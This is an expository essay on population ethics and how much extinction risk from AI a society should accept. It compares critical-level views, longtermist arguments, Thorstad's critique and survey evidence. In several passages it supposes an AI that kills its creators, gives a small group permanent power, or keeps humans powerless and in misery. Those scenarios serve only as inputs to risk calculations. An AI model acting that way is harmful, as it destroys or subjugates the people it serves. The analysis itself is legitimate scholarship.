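The theorem doesn't require a claim about whether possible people such as Ann and Dan are better off existing than not existing, but it does require one about how much their existence matters. When we added Dan to heads, we judged that an outcome with an extra person at 3 is exactly as good as one without.

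Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population*, derive the same family from the principle that it is better to give the higher well-being to whoever is more likely to exist. Suppose one possible person has a 90% chance of existing and another has a 10% chance, and society can give one of them a life at well-being level 10 and the other a life at level 4. Under this principle, society should give the better life to the person with the 90% chance. The principle seems hard to deny, but the theorem also needs several background axioms, which Spears and Zuber consider uncontroversial.

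### Where a person-affecting theorist would object

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest thinking of the people certain to exist as those already alive. On that reading, their main axiom favours an option only if it gives some living people better prospects and makes nobody's worse. A person-affecting theorist can readily accept this, so any objection they have must be to another axiom. Which one depends on whom they count.

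Someone who counts only living people has to reject anonymity. Suppose that a living person has a well-being of 10 and a future person has 5 in one outcome, and that these levels are swapped in another. Anonymity implies that the outcomes are equally good, but adding up only living people's well-being ranks the first higher.

In Parfit's example, Clare can have a child now who will live forty years, or wait and have a different child who will live eighty. Anonymity implies that eighty years are equally good whichever child lives them, and the Pareto principle implies that eighty years are better than forty for the same child. Together, these principles explain why the outcome is better if Clare waits. Anyone who rejects anonymity has to explain this another way or deny it.

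A person-affecting theorist who wants to keep this explanation can accept anonymity and deny that there is a single critical level. If they think adding someone is neutral at more than one level of well-being, Broome's argument means that they can't call every such addition exactly as good as adding nobody, so they have to say that we can't always compare populations of different sizes. This view contradicts the fixed critical level in the theorem by Blackorby and colleagues, and the assumption by Gustafsson and colleagues that we can compare any two outcomes that are certain. It is compatible with every axiom McCarthy and colleagues use, because their theorem allows non-existence to be incomparable with every life.

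### If populations of different size are not always comparable

In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) examine this position. They assume that we can always compare outcomes in which the same people exist, but not that we can compare populations of different sizes. They also keep the independence axiom and versions of continuity. Their main ethical axiom, Personal Good, applies when each possible person has the same probability of existing under both options. If each person's prospects, supposing they exist, are also the same, the options are equally good. If some people's prospects are better under one option and everyone else's are the same, that option is better.

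Society must therefore use the same kind of sum as before, but possibly with a range of critical levels instead of one. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range and better at some. In the example with ten living and ten future people, suppose the range runs from 0 to 6. Going ahead with AI is then better if the extinction risk is below 40% and worse if it is above about 53%. Between those risks, neither choice is better and they aren't equally good, so the ranking provides no single limit.

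The range could also start at 0 and have no upper end. Adding a miserable person would then make the outcome worse, while adding a happy person would make it neither better nor worse, as many person-affecting theorists believe. In the example, going ahead would be better if the risk were below 40%, but no risk above that would make it worse, because going ahead would still be better at a high enough critical level in the range.

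In the extreme case, which Lederman and colleagues compare to a view held by the philosopher Ralf Bader, every number is in the range and we can never compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Their example against it compares two options. The first gives a 51% chance of two people at welfare level 2 and otherwise one person at level 2. The second gives a 50% chance of two people at level 1 and otherwise one person at level 1. The first seems clearly better, since everyone who exists is twice as well off. But the expected number of people differs slightly, so we can't rank the options on the extreme view. Similarly, if AI carried a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and otherwise left the number of people unchanged, no amount of benefit to the living could make going ahead better than holding back.

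Gustafsson and colleagues also reject incomparability because it can leave people open to a series of exchanges that makes things worse. Suppose someone can't rank A against B, and A+ is slightly better than A but also can't be ranked against B. They might exchange A+ for B and then B for A, which they consider worse than A+. But they could avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second exchange.

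Lederman and colleagues show that even a limited range disappears if we add one more axiom, Negative Dominance. It rules out one lottery being better than another when none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. Consider two lotteries in which everyone who exists has a well-being of 5:

- In the first, Ann, Bob and Cat all exist on heads, and only Ann exists on tails.
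- In the second, Ann and Bob exist on heads, and Ann and Cat exist on tails.

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, and Bob and Cat each have a 50% chance of existing in each, so by Personal Good the lotteries are equally good. Raising Bob and Cat to 5.1 in the first lottery makes it better. But if the range of critical levels extends far enough on both sides of 5, we can't compare either outcome of the first lottery, with three people or one, to the outcomes of the second, which always have two. By Negative Dominance, the first lottery then can't be better. We can construct a case like this for any range, however narrow, so only a single critical level is compatible with both axioms.

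A person-affecting theorist can explain how a lottery could be better when none of its outcomes is, which Lederman and colleagues think would be hard to do. The first lottery gives Bob and Cat better lives if they exist and is no worse for Ann. Someone who thinks prospects matter because of what they offer particular people could therefore accept Personal Good and reject Negative Dominance. Lederman and colleagues discuss other responses, including denying that the same person can exist in different outcomes, and refusing to draw conclusions about populations from rankings of lotteries. The second has some appeal, because it seems natural to decide which outcomes are better before deciding which gambles are.

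Even without Negative Dominance, their result rules out averages and critical levels that vary with population size. In the example with everyone at 5, the values of a one-person population and a three-person population must add up to twice the value of a two-person population, so the third person has to add as much value as the second. The view that humanity's survival matters but its size does not is therefore compatible with the axioms Blackorby and colleagues use, but not with Personal Good.

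### Choosing the critical level

None of these theorems determines the critical level. Blackorby and colleagues require only that it not be negative, since otherwise adding someone with a life worse than neutral could make an outcome better. We can't infer it from people's preferences either. People's choices about their own lives may show how far those lives are above neutral, but these people exist whatever they choose, so their choices don't show when adding a person makes an outcome better. Parents who decide to have another child show how much they want one, not how much the child's life adds to the value of the outcome.

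We can still judge a proposed level by what it implies. A level of 0 implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, 101 million people at 1 have a slightly higher total well-being than a million people at 100. With a level of 6, each person at 1 subtracts 5 from the total, so the larger population is worse. But adding ten people at 5 then subtracts 10, while adding one person at −3 subtracts only 9, so creating one miserable person would be better than creating ten people with decent lives.

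A range of levels softens both problems by leaving more cases unranked. McCarthy and colleagues also describe a view on which adding lives barely worth living is an improvement, but no number of them could be worth as much as one excellent life. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but violates continuity. If a life without AI is barely worth living and a life with AI is excellent, even the smallest chance of an excellent life could outweigh any number of lives without AI.

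A society could also ask living people to choose the level. Their answer would be a preference about how many people there should be, and a later generation might answer differently. A generation that chose 10 would try to divert the asteroid, but one that chose 20 would not.

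## How longtermist valuations change the acceptable risk

Once possible people count, the limit on extinction risk depends on how many of them there could be and how well they would live. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist, are a leading moral concern now. The longtermist argument against risking extinction has three premises:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, far more people will probably live in the future than are alive today.
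2. Their lives will be good on balance.
3. More good lives make an outcome better, whenever those lives take place.

If all three are true, the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a small part of what extinction costs.

The usual support for the first premise is simple multiplication. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several such estimates before criticising them. The philosopher William MacAskill supposes that 10 billion people live in each century for another 500 million years. That gives 50 million billion future lives, or about six million for every person alive today. If humanity settled the Milky Way, the number of future lives could reach 10³⁶.

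The third premise follows from the total view, though a person-affecting theorist would deny it. The premise also rules out discounting well-being, since at a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population would be worth only about 100 years at today's level. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) note that someone who refuses to discount well-being can still discount later consumption, because richer people gain less from each extra dollar.

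### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to disagree. He thinks so because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so extinction could prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

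With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. If only living people count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. But suppose the survivors of the first war would rebuild, and humanity would then number 8 billion for a billion years. The second war would also prevent about 100 million billion births.

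Utilitarians would accept Parfit's conclusion because extinction would prevent future happiness. Parfit adds that people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could also accept it if they care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. For them, the loss from extinction would not have to grow in proportion to the number of people who would have lived.

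### Adding the future to the risk limit

Let V be the total well-being of living people and W the total well-being of everyone born later. V₀ and W₀ are their values without AI, V₁ and W₁ are their values if AI succeeds, and extinction reduces both to 0. The limit then becomes

**acceptable risk = 1 − (V₀ + W₀) / (V₁ + W₁)**

Suppose V₀ is 1 and V₁ is 3, so that successful AI would triple living people's well-being. If only living people count, the limit is 1 − 1/3, or 66.7%. If future people count too, with W₀ at 100 and W₁ at 101, the limit falls to 1 − 101/104, or 2.9%, because most of the well-being at stake is future people's, which AI would improve by only 1%. But if AI would also triple future people's well-being, so that W₁ is 300, the limit returns to 1 − 101/303, or 66.7%.

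Counting a vast future lowers the acceptable extinction risk only if AI improves that future by a smaller proportion than it improves living people's lives. If the proportion is larger, counting the future raises the acceptable risk. With W₁ at 1,000, a society should accept a risk of up to 90%.

AI could also make the future worse without killing anyone, for example by giving a small group permanent power over everyone else. If W₁ were 98, the acceptable extinction risk would be 0. If W₁ were lower, a longtermist would reject even an AI that had no risk of causing extinction and tripled the well-being of everyone alive. Whether a government may impose such a valuation on citizens who don't share it is a separate question.

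The acceptable risk depends heavily on what happens if society holds back. If it never develops AI, W₁ might be many times W₀, but if it only waits for a safer system, W₀ will be almost as large as W₁.

### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the same stars powered computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

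But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change when we settle them by more than a few decades. A delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of a billion-year future, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of losing that future by one percentage point. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

Launching AI ten years earlier would make W₁ larger than W₀ by about one part in 100 million. A longtermist should therefore accept no more than a one-in-100-million extra risk of extinction for a ten-year head start. The expansion of the universe adds little to the value of launching earlier. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently beyond us. Avoiding that loss alone for ten years would justify a risk of one in 500 million.

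Bostrom recognised that someone who counts only existing people can't reason in this way. In his later model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people would wait only 8.8 years. Someone concerned only with a billion-year future would wait about 330 years, until the risk was one in 50 million. That assumes safety work keeps reducing the risk at the same rate and nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime.

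### Dangers that AI might remove

The second assumption matters most if AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of extinction from some other cause, and successful AI would end that danger. Someone concerned only with the far future would launch after about 64 years, at a 1.9% risk from AI. If the other danger were 1% a year, they would launch after 22 years, at a 16% risk from AI. Both waits are longer than living people would choose for themselves, but a longtermist can still have good reason to accept a substantial risk from AI.

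Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival. They use the term "state risk" for danger that builds up for as long as a society stays at a certain level of technology. For instance, every year spent with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent a nuclear war adds to the chance of one. If humanity spends 100 years in a state with a 0.2% yearly risk, its chance of surviving is 82%, compared with 90% if it gets through in 50 years. If it stays there permanently, catastrophe is eventually certain.

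Other dangers, called transition risks, come from developing something new. If humanity must carry out ten experiments, each with a 2% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is also 82%, but here it makes no difference whether the experiments take 100 years or 50. Stopping before the experiments would be safest. If doing them close together makes each one more dangerous, going faster lowers the chance of survival.

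Faster growth may also make people willing to pay more for safety, since they value life more relative to consumption as they get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this increased spending on safety can make the yearly risk of catastrophe rise at first and then fall towards zero. In their main example, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Skipping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

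A longtermist would accept an extra risk of about 1% for that gain, a million times the risk that a ten-year head start justifies when the only benefit is starting earlier. If the whole 35% chance of catastrophe also came from dangers other than AI, and successful AI removed all of them, a longtermist choosing between AI now and no AI ever would accept a risk of up to 1 − 65/100, or 35%.

These figures depend on several favourable assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model an acceleration of every technology at once, but AI might make pathogens easier to engineer before it improves vaccines. They also assume that governments spend sensibly on safety. A critic of an early draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are, in which case getting richer would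 not necessarily make them safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest long-term risk is typically above zero and may be high.

AI carries both kinds of danger, since an existing system could fail at any time and each more capable system could fail in a new way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both use a scenario in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with half the danger coming from time spent at each level of capability and half from the steps between levels. A pause stops the danger from new steps, while the danger from existing systems continues but shrinks as researchers learn more about safety.

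In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If that extra year came before any of the danger arose, and the pause itself carried no risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 39%. But slowing down without learning more about safety would raise the risk in this scenario, because people would spend longer with each dangerous system. However much longtermists value the future, if they want the lowest possible extinction risk, they still need to know whether the added research would lower the risk more than the added exposure would raise it.

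### AI successors

The formula gives extinction a value of 0, which assumes that nobody whose well-being counts is left afterwards. But AI systems that replaced us might have good lives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this possibility in a measure of social welfare by giving AI systems a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 treats AI as only a tool, so the resources it uses against human intentions are a pure loss. If the weight is 1, AI systems count as our descendants, and even the collapse of human consumption could be acceptable if their civilisation were good enough.

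The limit in the earlier example was 2.9%. If AI systems that killed everyone went on to have lives worth 80 in total, counting those lives at full weight would raise the limit to (104 − 101)/(104 − 80), or 12.5%. Counting them at half weight would raise it to 4.7%. If their lives were worth 101 and counted at full weight, killing everyone would be no worse than holding back, and society should accept any level of risk.

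Few people would welcome that conclusion, but longtermists can't avoid it just by pointing to the size of the future. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk refers to the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which machines could continue without us. Anyone who values the number of good lives, regardless of who lives them, must explain why those lives should be human. A better reply is that we have little reason to expect a system that killed its creators to fill the universe with good lives. Catalini and colleagues measure the AI civilisation's welfare by the resources it uses, but a system can use a lot of energy without experiencing anything.

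A successful outcome could also include digital minds. Bostrom estimates that the same supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated lives a century, compared with 10²³ biological ones. If only advanced AI could create those minds, and a society that held back would never create them, W₁ could be up to a million billion times W₀. The limit would then be close to 100%, even if human extinction left no successors. This calculation again compares having AI with never having it. Counting digital minds changes the limit very little if society could create the same minds safely a century later.

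### How many future lives to expect

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but objects to the arithmetic. He thinks longtermists often multiply the number of people a place could support by how long it could support them, without asking whether humanity is likely to last that long or have that many children.

In a later paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this apparently tiny change concerns the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about two in a million, but many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

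If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were 1% every century, removing this century's risk would also add one century, raising the expected number from 99 to 100. People who think extinction is likely may therefore have a weaker case for preventing it than they suppose, unless the danger is temporary.

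Reducing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Thorstad considers a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. One published estimate put its cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Allowing for a total extinction risk of 20% a century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

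Population may also shrink. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the figure is well below two. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe causes extinction. He doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, because birth rates are falling in those groups too and their descendants may not want as many children.

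Much smaller futures still make a large difference to the acceptable risk from AI. In the table below, V₀ is still 1, V₁ is still 3, and AI makes future people neither better nor worse off. Each future person lives for 80 years, and the 8 billion living people have an average of 40 years left.

| Expected future lives | W₀ and W₁ | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 0 | 66.7% |
| 30 billion (birth rates stay low) | 7.5 | 19% |
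| 40 billion (20% extinction risk per century) | 10 | 15% |
| 1 trillion (1% extinction risk per century) | 250 | 0.8% |
| 50 million billion (MacAskill's estimate) | 12.5 million | 1 in 6 million |

Even the smallest of these futures lowers the limit from 66.7% to 19%. Thorstad's corrections are therefore a serious problem for the claim that reducing extinction risk is vastly more important than anything else, but a much smaller one for the claim that living people's interests alone allow too much risk. The distinction between risk in one century and total risk also matters less here, because the people who launch an AI system decide whether to take that gamble, even though we may not be able to make distant centuries safer.

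Longtermists can also reply that the danger may be temporary, a view known as the time of perils. If this century's risk is 20% and the risk in every later century is 0.1%, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. Someone who gave the first case only a 10% chance and the second 90% would still expect to gain about 21 centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to think the risk could fall, which is that richer societies may buy more safety.

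Thorstad doubts that many thousands of generations would all cooperate. If one generation ran a 10% risk, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. He also points out that longtermists had overlooked at least three important factors in their calculations, so they have probably overlooked others. This is a good reason to distrust a limit of one in six million, but a weaker reason to prefer 66.7%, because leaving future people out is the same as being certain that W is 0.

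### Catastrophes with survivors

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden show that this depends on what determines how many children people have. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more land and food each, can support larger families, and multiply until they reach the limit again. But if social customs determine family size, the population may never catch up. In that case, a war that killed half of humanity would leave every later generation half as large as it would otherwise have been.

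A third model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates, allows for a worse result. When workers are scarce, wages rise, which makes time spent raising children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people causes an even larger proportional fall in the long-run population. They caution against relying on that figure, but they give a more robust example in which a war kills half the people and destroys half the factories, machines and other capital. Wages and wealth per person stay the same, so people have no economic reason to have larger families than before.

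If populations don't recover, Parfit's ranking can reverse even for someone who counts all future lives equally. A war that killed 99% of people would eliminate 99% of future lives, and a war that killed everyone would eliminate only 1% more. AI could also cause catastrophes that permanently reduce the population, which the formula leaves out. A 2% risk of AI permanently halving the population, with equally good lives for those who remained, would be as bad for the future as a 1% risk of extinction. A longtermist would have to count such risks too, so the highest extinction risk they could accept would fall.

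Alexandrie and Eden use the same reasoning to challenge longtermist priorities. They estimate that saving a person from malaria with bed nets and giving them an average share of the world's capital would cost about $45,000. If the extra person permanently raised the population by the same proportion, spending $100 this way could add 275 billion lives in the long run, over 1,000 times as many as a leading estimate for biosecurity spending. They warn against taking the number literally, because it depends on today's patterns of childbearing lasting indefinitely.

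Longtermists can accept all this and still want a low limit on extinction risk. The argument shows that other uses of money compete with preventing extinction, but it doesn't make extinction any less bad. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that AI might bring back Malthusian conditions, if machines multiplied until they ran short of energy or land. Smaller disasters would then affect the total population only temporarily, and Parfit's comparison would hold again, though many of the lives at stake might be machines'.

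### Would future lives be good?

Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think that lives today are typically worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably provide at least decent conditions. But it might not choose to, since rich societies already tolerate much suffering that they could prevent. Alexandrie and Eden cite the philosophers David Benatar and Richard Pettigrew as dissenters from the usual view that extinction would be worse than survival.

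The longtermist argument is very sensitive to this premise. In the earlier case where V₀ is 1 and V₁ is 3, if W is −0.5 with or without AI, the limit rises from 66.7% to 80%, because extinction would prevent more suffering than happiness among future people. If W were −1, the negative value of the future would cancel out the value of living people's lives without AI, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

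Someone unsure about the future can average over the possibilities. If there is a 60% chance that W is 100 and a 40% chance that it is −100, its expected value is 20, and the limit is 1 − 21/23, or 8.7%. If W were certain to be 100, the limit would be 2%. So a longtermist can be quite pessimistic and still accept far less risk than living people would for themselves, as long as the good futures outweigh the bad ones on average.

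Longtermists can add that survival leaves later generations free to act on what they learn. If life became terrible, they could try to improve it or decide to have no more children, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This reply is strong if later people control their own future. It is weaker for AI, because a system that made humans powerless without killing them could keep both people and digital minds in misery for a very long time, and nobody could end it.

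## What living people's concern for their descendants adds

A society that counts only living people's preferences can still give weight to later generations, because most living people care to some extent about what happens after they die. If they would hate humanity to die out, they will accept less extinction risk. How much less depends on what they want for their successors and how much they want it. This approach avoids the dispute over whether possible people count morally.

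### Descendants in a living person's utility

The longtermist formula added the well-being of everyone born later, W, to the well-being of living people, V. Economists use the term intergenerational altruism for the weight that living people themselves give to later generations. If we call that weight a, and let it run from 0 to 1, the formula becomes

**acceptable risk = 1 − (V₀ + aW₀) / (V₁ + aW₁)**

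Suppose again that V₀ is 1, V₁ is 3, and W is 10 with or without AI, where a W of 10 means about 40 billion future lives. With a weight of 0, the limit is 66.7%. A weight of 0.01 lowers it only to 64.5%, a weight of 0.1 to 50%, and full weight to 15%. But if W is 12.5 million, as in MacAskill's estimate, even a weight of 0.001 lowers the limit to about one in 6,000.

Few people's concern grows with the number of descendants in this way. Someone who wants humanity to carry on probably wants it about as much whether 40 billion or 50 million billion people are still to come. Their concern is closer to a fixed loss if humanity ends, so adding more future people does not keep lowering their limit.

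Wanting later generations to live well is also different from wanting them to exist. A woman might sell her house to save any future grandchildren from hunger and yet not mind having no grandchildren. This concern matters a great deal for the storage of nuclear waste, but it gives her no reason to oppose extinction, which would leave no grandchildren to go hungry. Of the two desires, only wanting later generations to exist lowers the limit on extinction risk, and survey questions are often about wanting them to live well.

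V already includes people's concern for their own survival, as well as the survival of children and grandchildren who are alive today. Adding their grandparents' concern to their own utilities risks counting the same welfare twice. Altruism therefore adds only concern for grandchildren not yet born and for more distant people.

### Spending to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much income a society should give up to make it safer. In his model, a typical person chooses how much to spend on safety, x, so as to maximise

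u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β(V + W_F)

Here u(c) is the utility of what they have left to consume, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after the spending, β discounts the future, V is the value of the rest of their own life, and W_F is the value they give to future generations.

Jones first sets W_F to zero. American government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He assumes that the risk over the next ten years is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

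He then adds one future population the size of today's. He values each future life at twice an average remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average living person. This roughly triples what is at stake. Optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP, and the risk falls to 0.56%. Spending less than triples because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before and requires people to give up consumption they value more.

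Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP without future generations and 18.4% with them. Including them also reduced the share of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing from 33% to 15%. When he let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average without future generations was 20.7%, so uncertainty about the risk can matter as much as a modest concern for descendants.

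All these percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point. He values the life people would have left after those ten years at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the cut is worth only about 0.4 years. His formula seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the gain in safety, but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption and nothing else changed, the first dollar would buy living people about 42 cents' worth of safety, so they should spend nothing for their own sakes. With future generations included, the first dollar would buy about $1.55 worth, and the best level of spending would be around 5% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, then, only concern for descendants would justify any spending.

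This model assumes AI is coming anyway, so caring more about the future always favours more spending on safety. If the decision is whether to go ahead with AI, the effect of caring about the future depends on how much AI would improve future lives. If one future population is worth twice as much as living people's remaining lives and AI leaves it unchanged, the limit in the earlier example falls from 66.7% to 40%. As with the longtermist formula, the limit would not fall if AI improved that population's lives in the same proportion as living people's.

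In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. In Jones's baseline they are the same, and W_F measures any difference between them. Jones chose the size of W_F to illustrate what he calls a quite limited degree of altruism and did not estimate it from evidence.

### Why births offset deaths but not extinction

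In the family line that Growiec and Prettner describe, births make up for individual deaths. A family with one death and one birth each year, for example, stays at 100 people if it starts with 100. Someone who cares equally about all its members, including those not yet born, can expect 100 people to enjoy any benefit that arrives a century from now, although nearly all of them will be different people. Extinction would kill all 100 and leave nobody to have children.

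Growiec and Prettner calculate how much each kind of decision-maker discounts the future if the only reason for discounting is the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it. In the table, the population is constant, m is an individual's yearly chance of dying, and M is the yearly chance of extinction. The last column uses m = 1.25% and M = 0.2%.

| Whose interests count | Yearly discount factor | Weight on a benefit 100 years away |
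|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 23% |
| A line of genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α) | 44% |
| A family | 1 − M | 82% |
| All of humanity, for a social planner | 1 − M | 82% |

The second row is based on an evolutionary view, in which one birth doesn't fully replace one death because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The parameter α is the share of the genome that survives each replacement, and the 44% figure is the result when α is a half. The planner's factor in the last row holds only in the long run.

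If the individual death rate doubled and births rose to match, the selfish person's weight on the distant benefit would fall from 23% to 7%, but the family's would stay at 82%. If extinction risk doubled instead, the selfish person's weight would fall to 19% and the family's to 67%. More births could compensate for a higher extinction risk only by making the family larger if it survived, and they could not bring the family back after extinction.

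This gives the family a much stronger reason to avoid a one-time gamble. With the same numbers, the selfish person's future is worth an expected 69 years or so at today's level, so a 1% risk of extinction reduces its expected value by about eight months. The family's future is worth 500 years for each of its members, so the same risk reduces its expected value by five years per member.

The family also gains less from AI. Suppose AI halved the death rate and people had fewer children, so that the population stayed the same. The selfish person would accept up to a 43% risk of extinction for this, but the family would accept none, because it would have as many members at every date as before. The high limits that come from longer lives therefore depend on people caring who is alive, not only how many. Most people don't regard a new baby as making up for their own death, so they probably fall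 somewhere between the selfish person and the family.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox, in which a family that expects extinction has less reason to prevent it. If people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, will reduce the risk, they can expect a longer future and so have more reason to pay for that measure.

### How bad people think extinction is

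The models assume a degree of altruism, and only evidence about actual people can show how altruistic they are. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented a version of Parfit's three outcomes to 2,507 people, who were either members of the British and American public or students at Oxford. The outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible.

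Participants first ranked the outcomes. Most gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. Those participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues counted the second answer as judging extinction uniquely bad. They randomly gave each participant one version of the question, so the table compares different groups of people. It includes only those who gave the expected ranking.

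| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The Oxford students saw only the first and last versions, and the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% to 77%. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was 86% in the first version and 95% in the last.

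Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and don't think about the long term unless prompted. The zebra and sterility results support the point about victims, because people feel less for zebras and sterility kills nobody. The sterility version also comes closest to separating a wish for successors from the fear of death. But it takes away people's chance to have children, so it can't separate concern for one's own family from concern for humanity. In the American sample, its result was not clearly different from the result for the plain question.

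We can use these answers to estimate a rough limit on risk. Suppose the badness of a catastrophe is proportional to the number of deaths, with an extra loss if humanity has no future. Killing 80% of people then has a badness of 0.8, and killing everyone has a badness of 1 plus the extra loss. The second difference is greater only if the extra loss is more than 0.6, or 60% as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. In the earlier example, where successful AI triples living people's well-being, an extra loss of exactly 0.6 lowers the limit from 66.7% to 56%. So if their answers reflected their preferences, most people who saw the plain question would accept a limit between 56% and 67%, and most people who read about the very good future would accept one below 56%, though we can't tell from the survey how far below.

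The change in answers could have other explanations. People given the plain question weren't told that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover. Someone who expected them to die out anyway would see little difference between the two catastrophes, however much they valued the future. People given the reminder learned that recovery was possible, so they received new information as well as a prompt to think. They were also asked directly to consider the long-term consequences, which some may have taken as a hint about the right answer.

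In all the versions, people judge how bad the outcomes are, which might not match what they would give up to avoid them. Someone can sincerely judge extinction uniquely bad for the world and still accept a risk of it for a longer life.

### Whether people see new happy lives as a gain

A person who thinks that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad has one less reason to regret extinction. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the public shares this view. It asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and an extremely unhappy person 3.08.

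Participants therefore thought that adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. This conflicts with both Narveson's neutrality and the asymmetry that Frick defends. Participants even rated adding a person with a neutral life as a slight improvement, with a score of 4.23. In a survey by Dean Spears that Caviola and colleagues describe, only 15% of people thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the chance that the child's life would be miserable but not the chance that it would be happy.

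An average of 5.06 doesn't show that the public accepts the total view, since a fair number of people could have answered 4. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted happiness to clearly outweigh suffering before they considered a population's existence good overall. Even when the happy and unhappy experiences were equally intense, people said on average that 62% of the population had to be happy. Anyone who applies that standard and expects half of future people to be unhappy would see the future population's existence as a loss.

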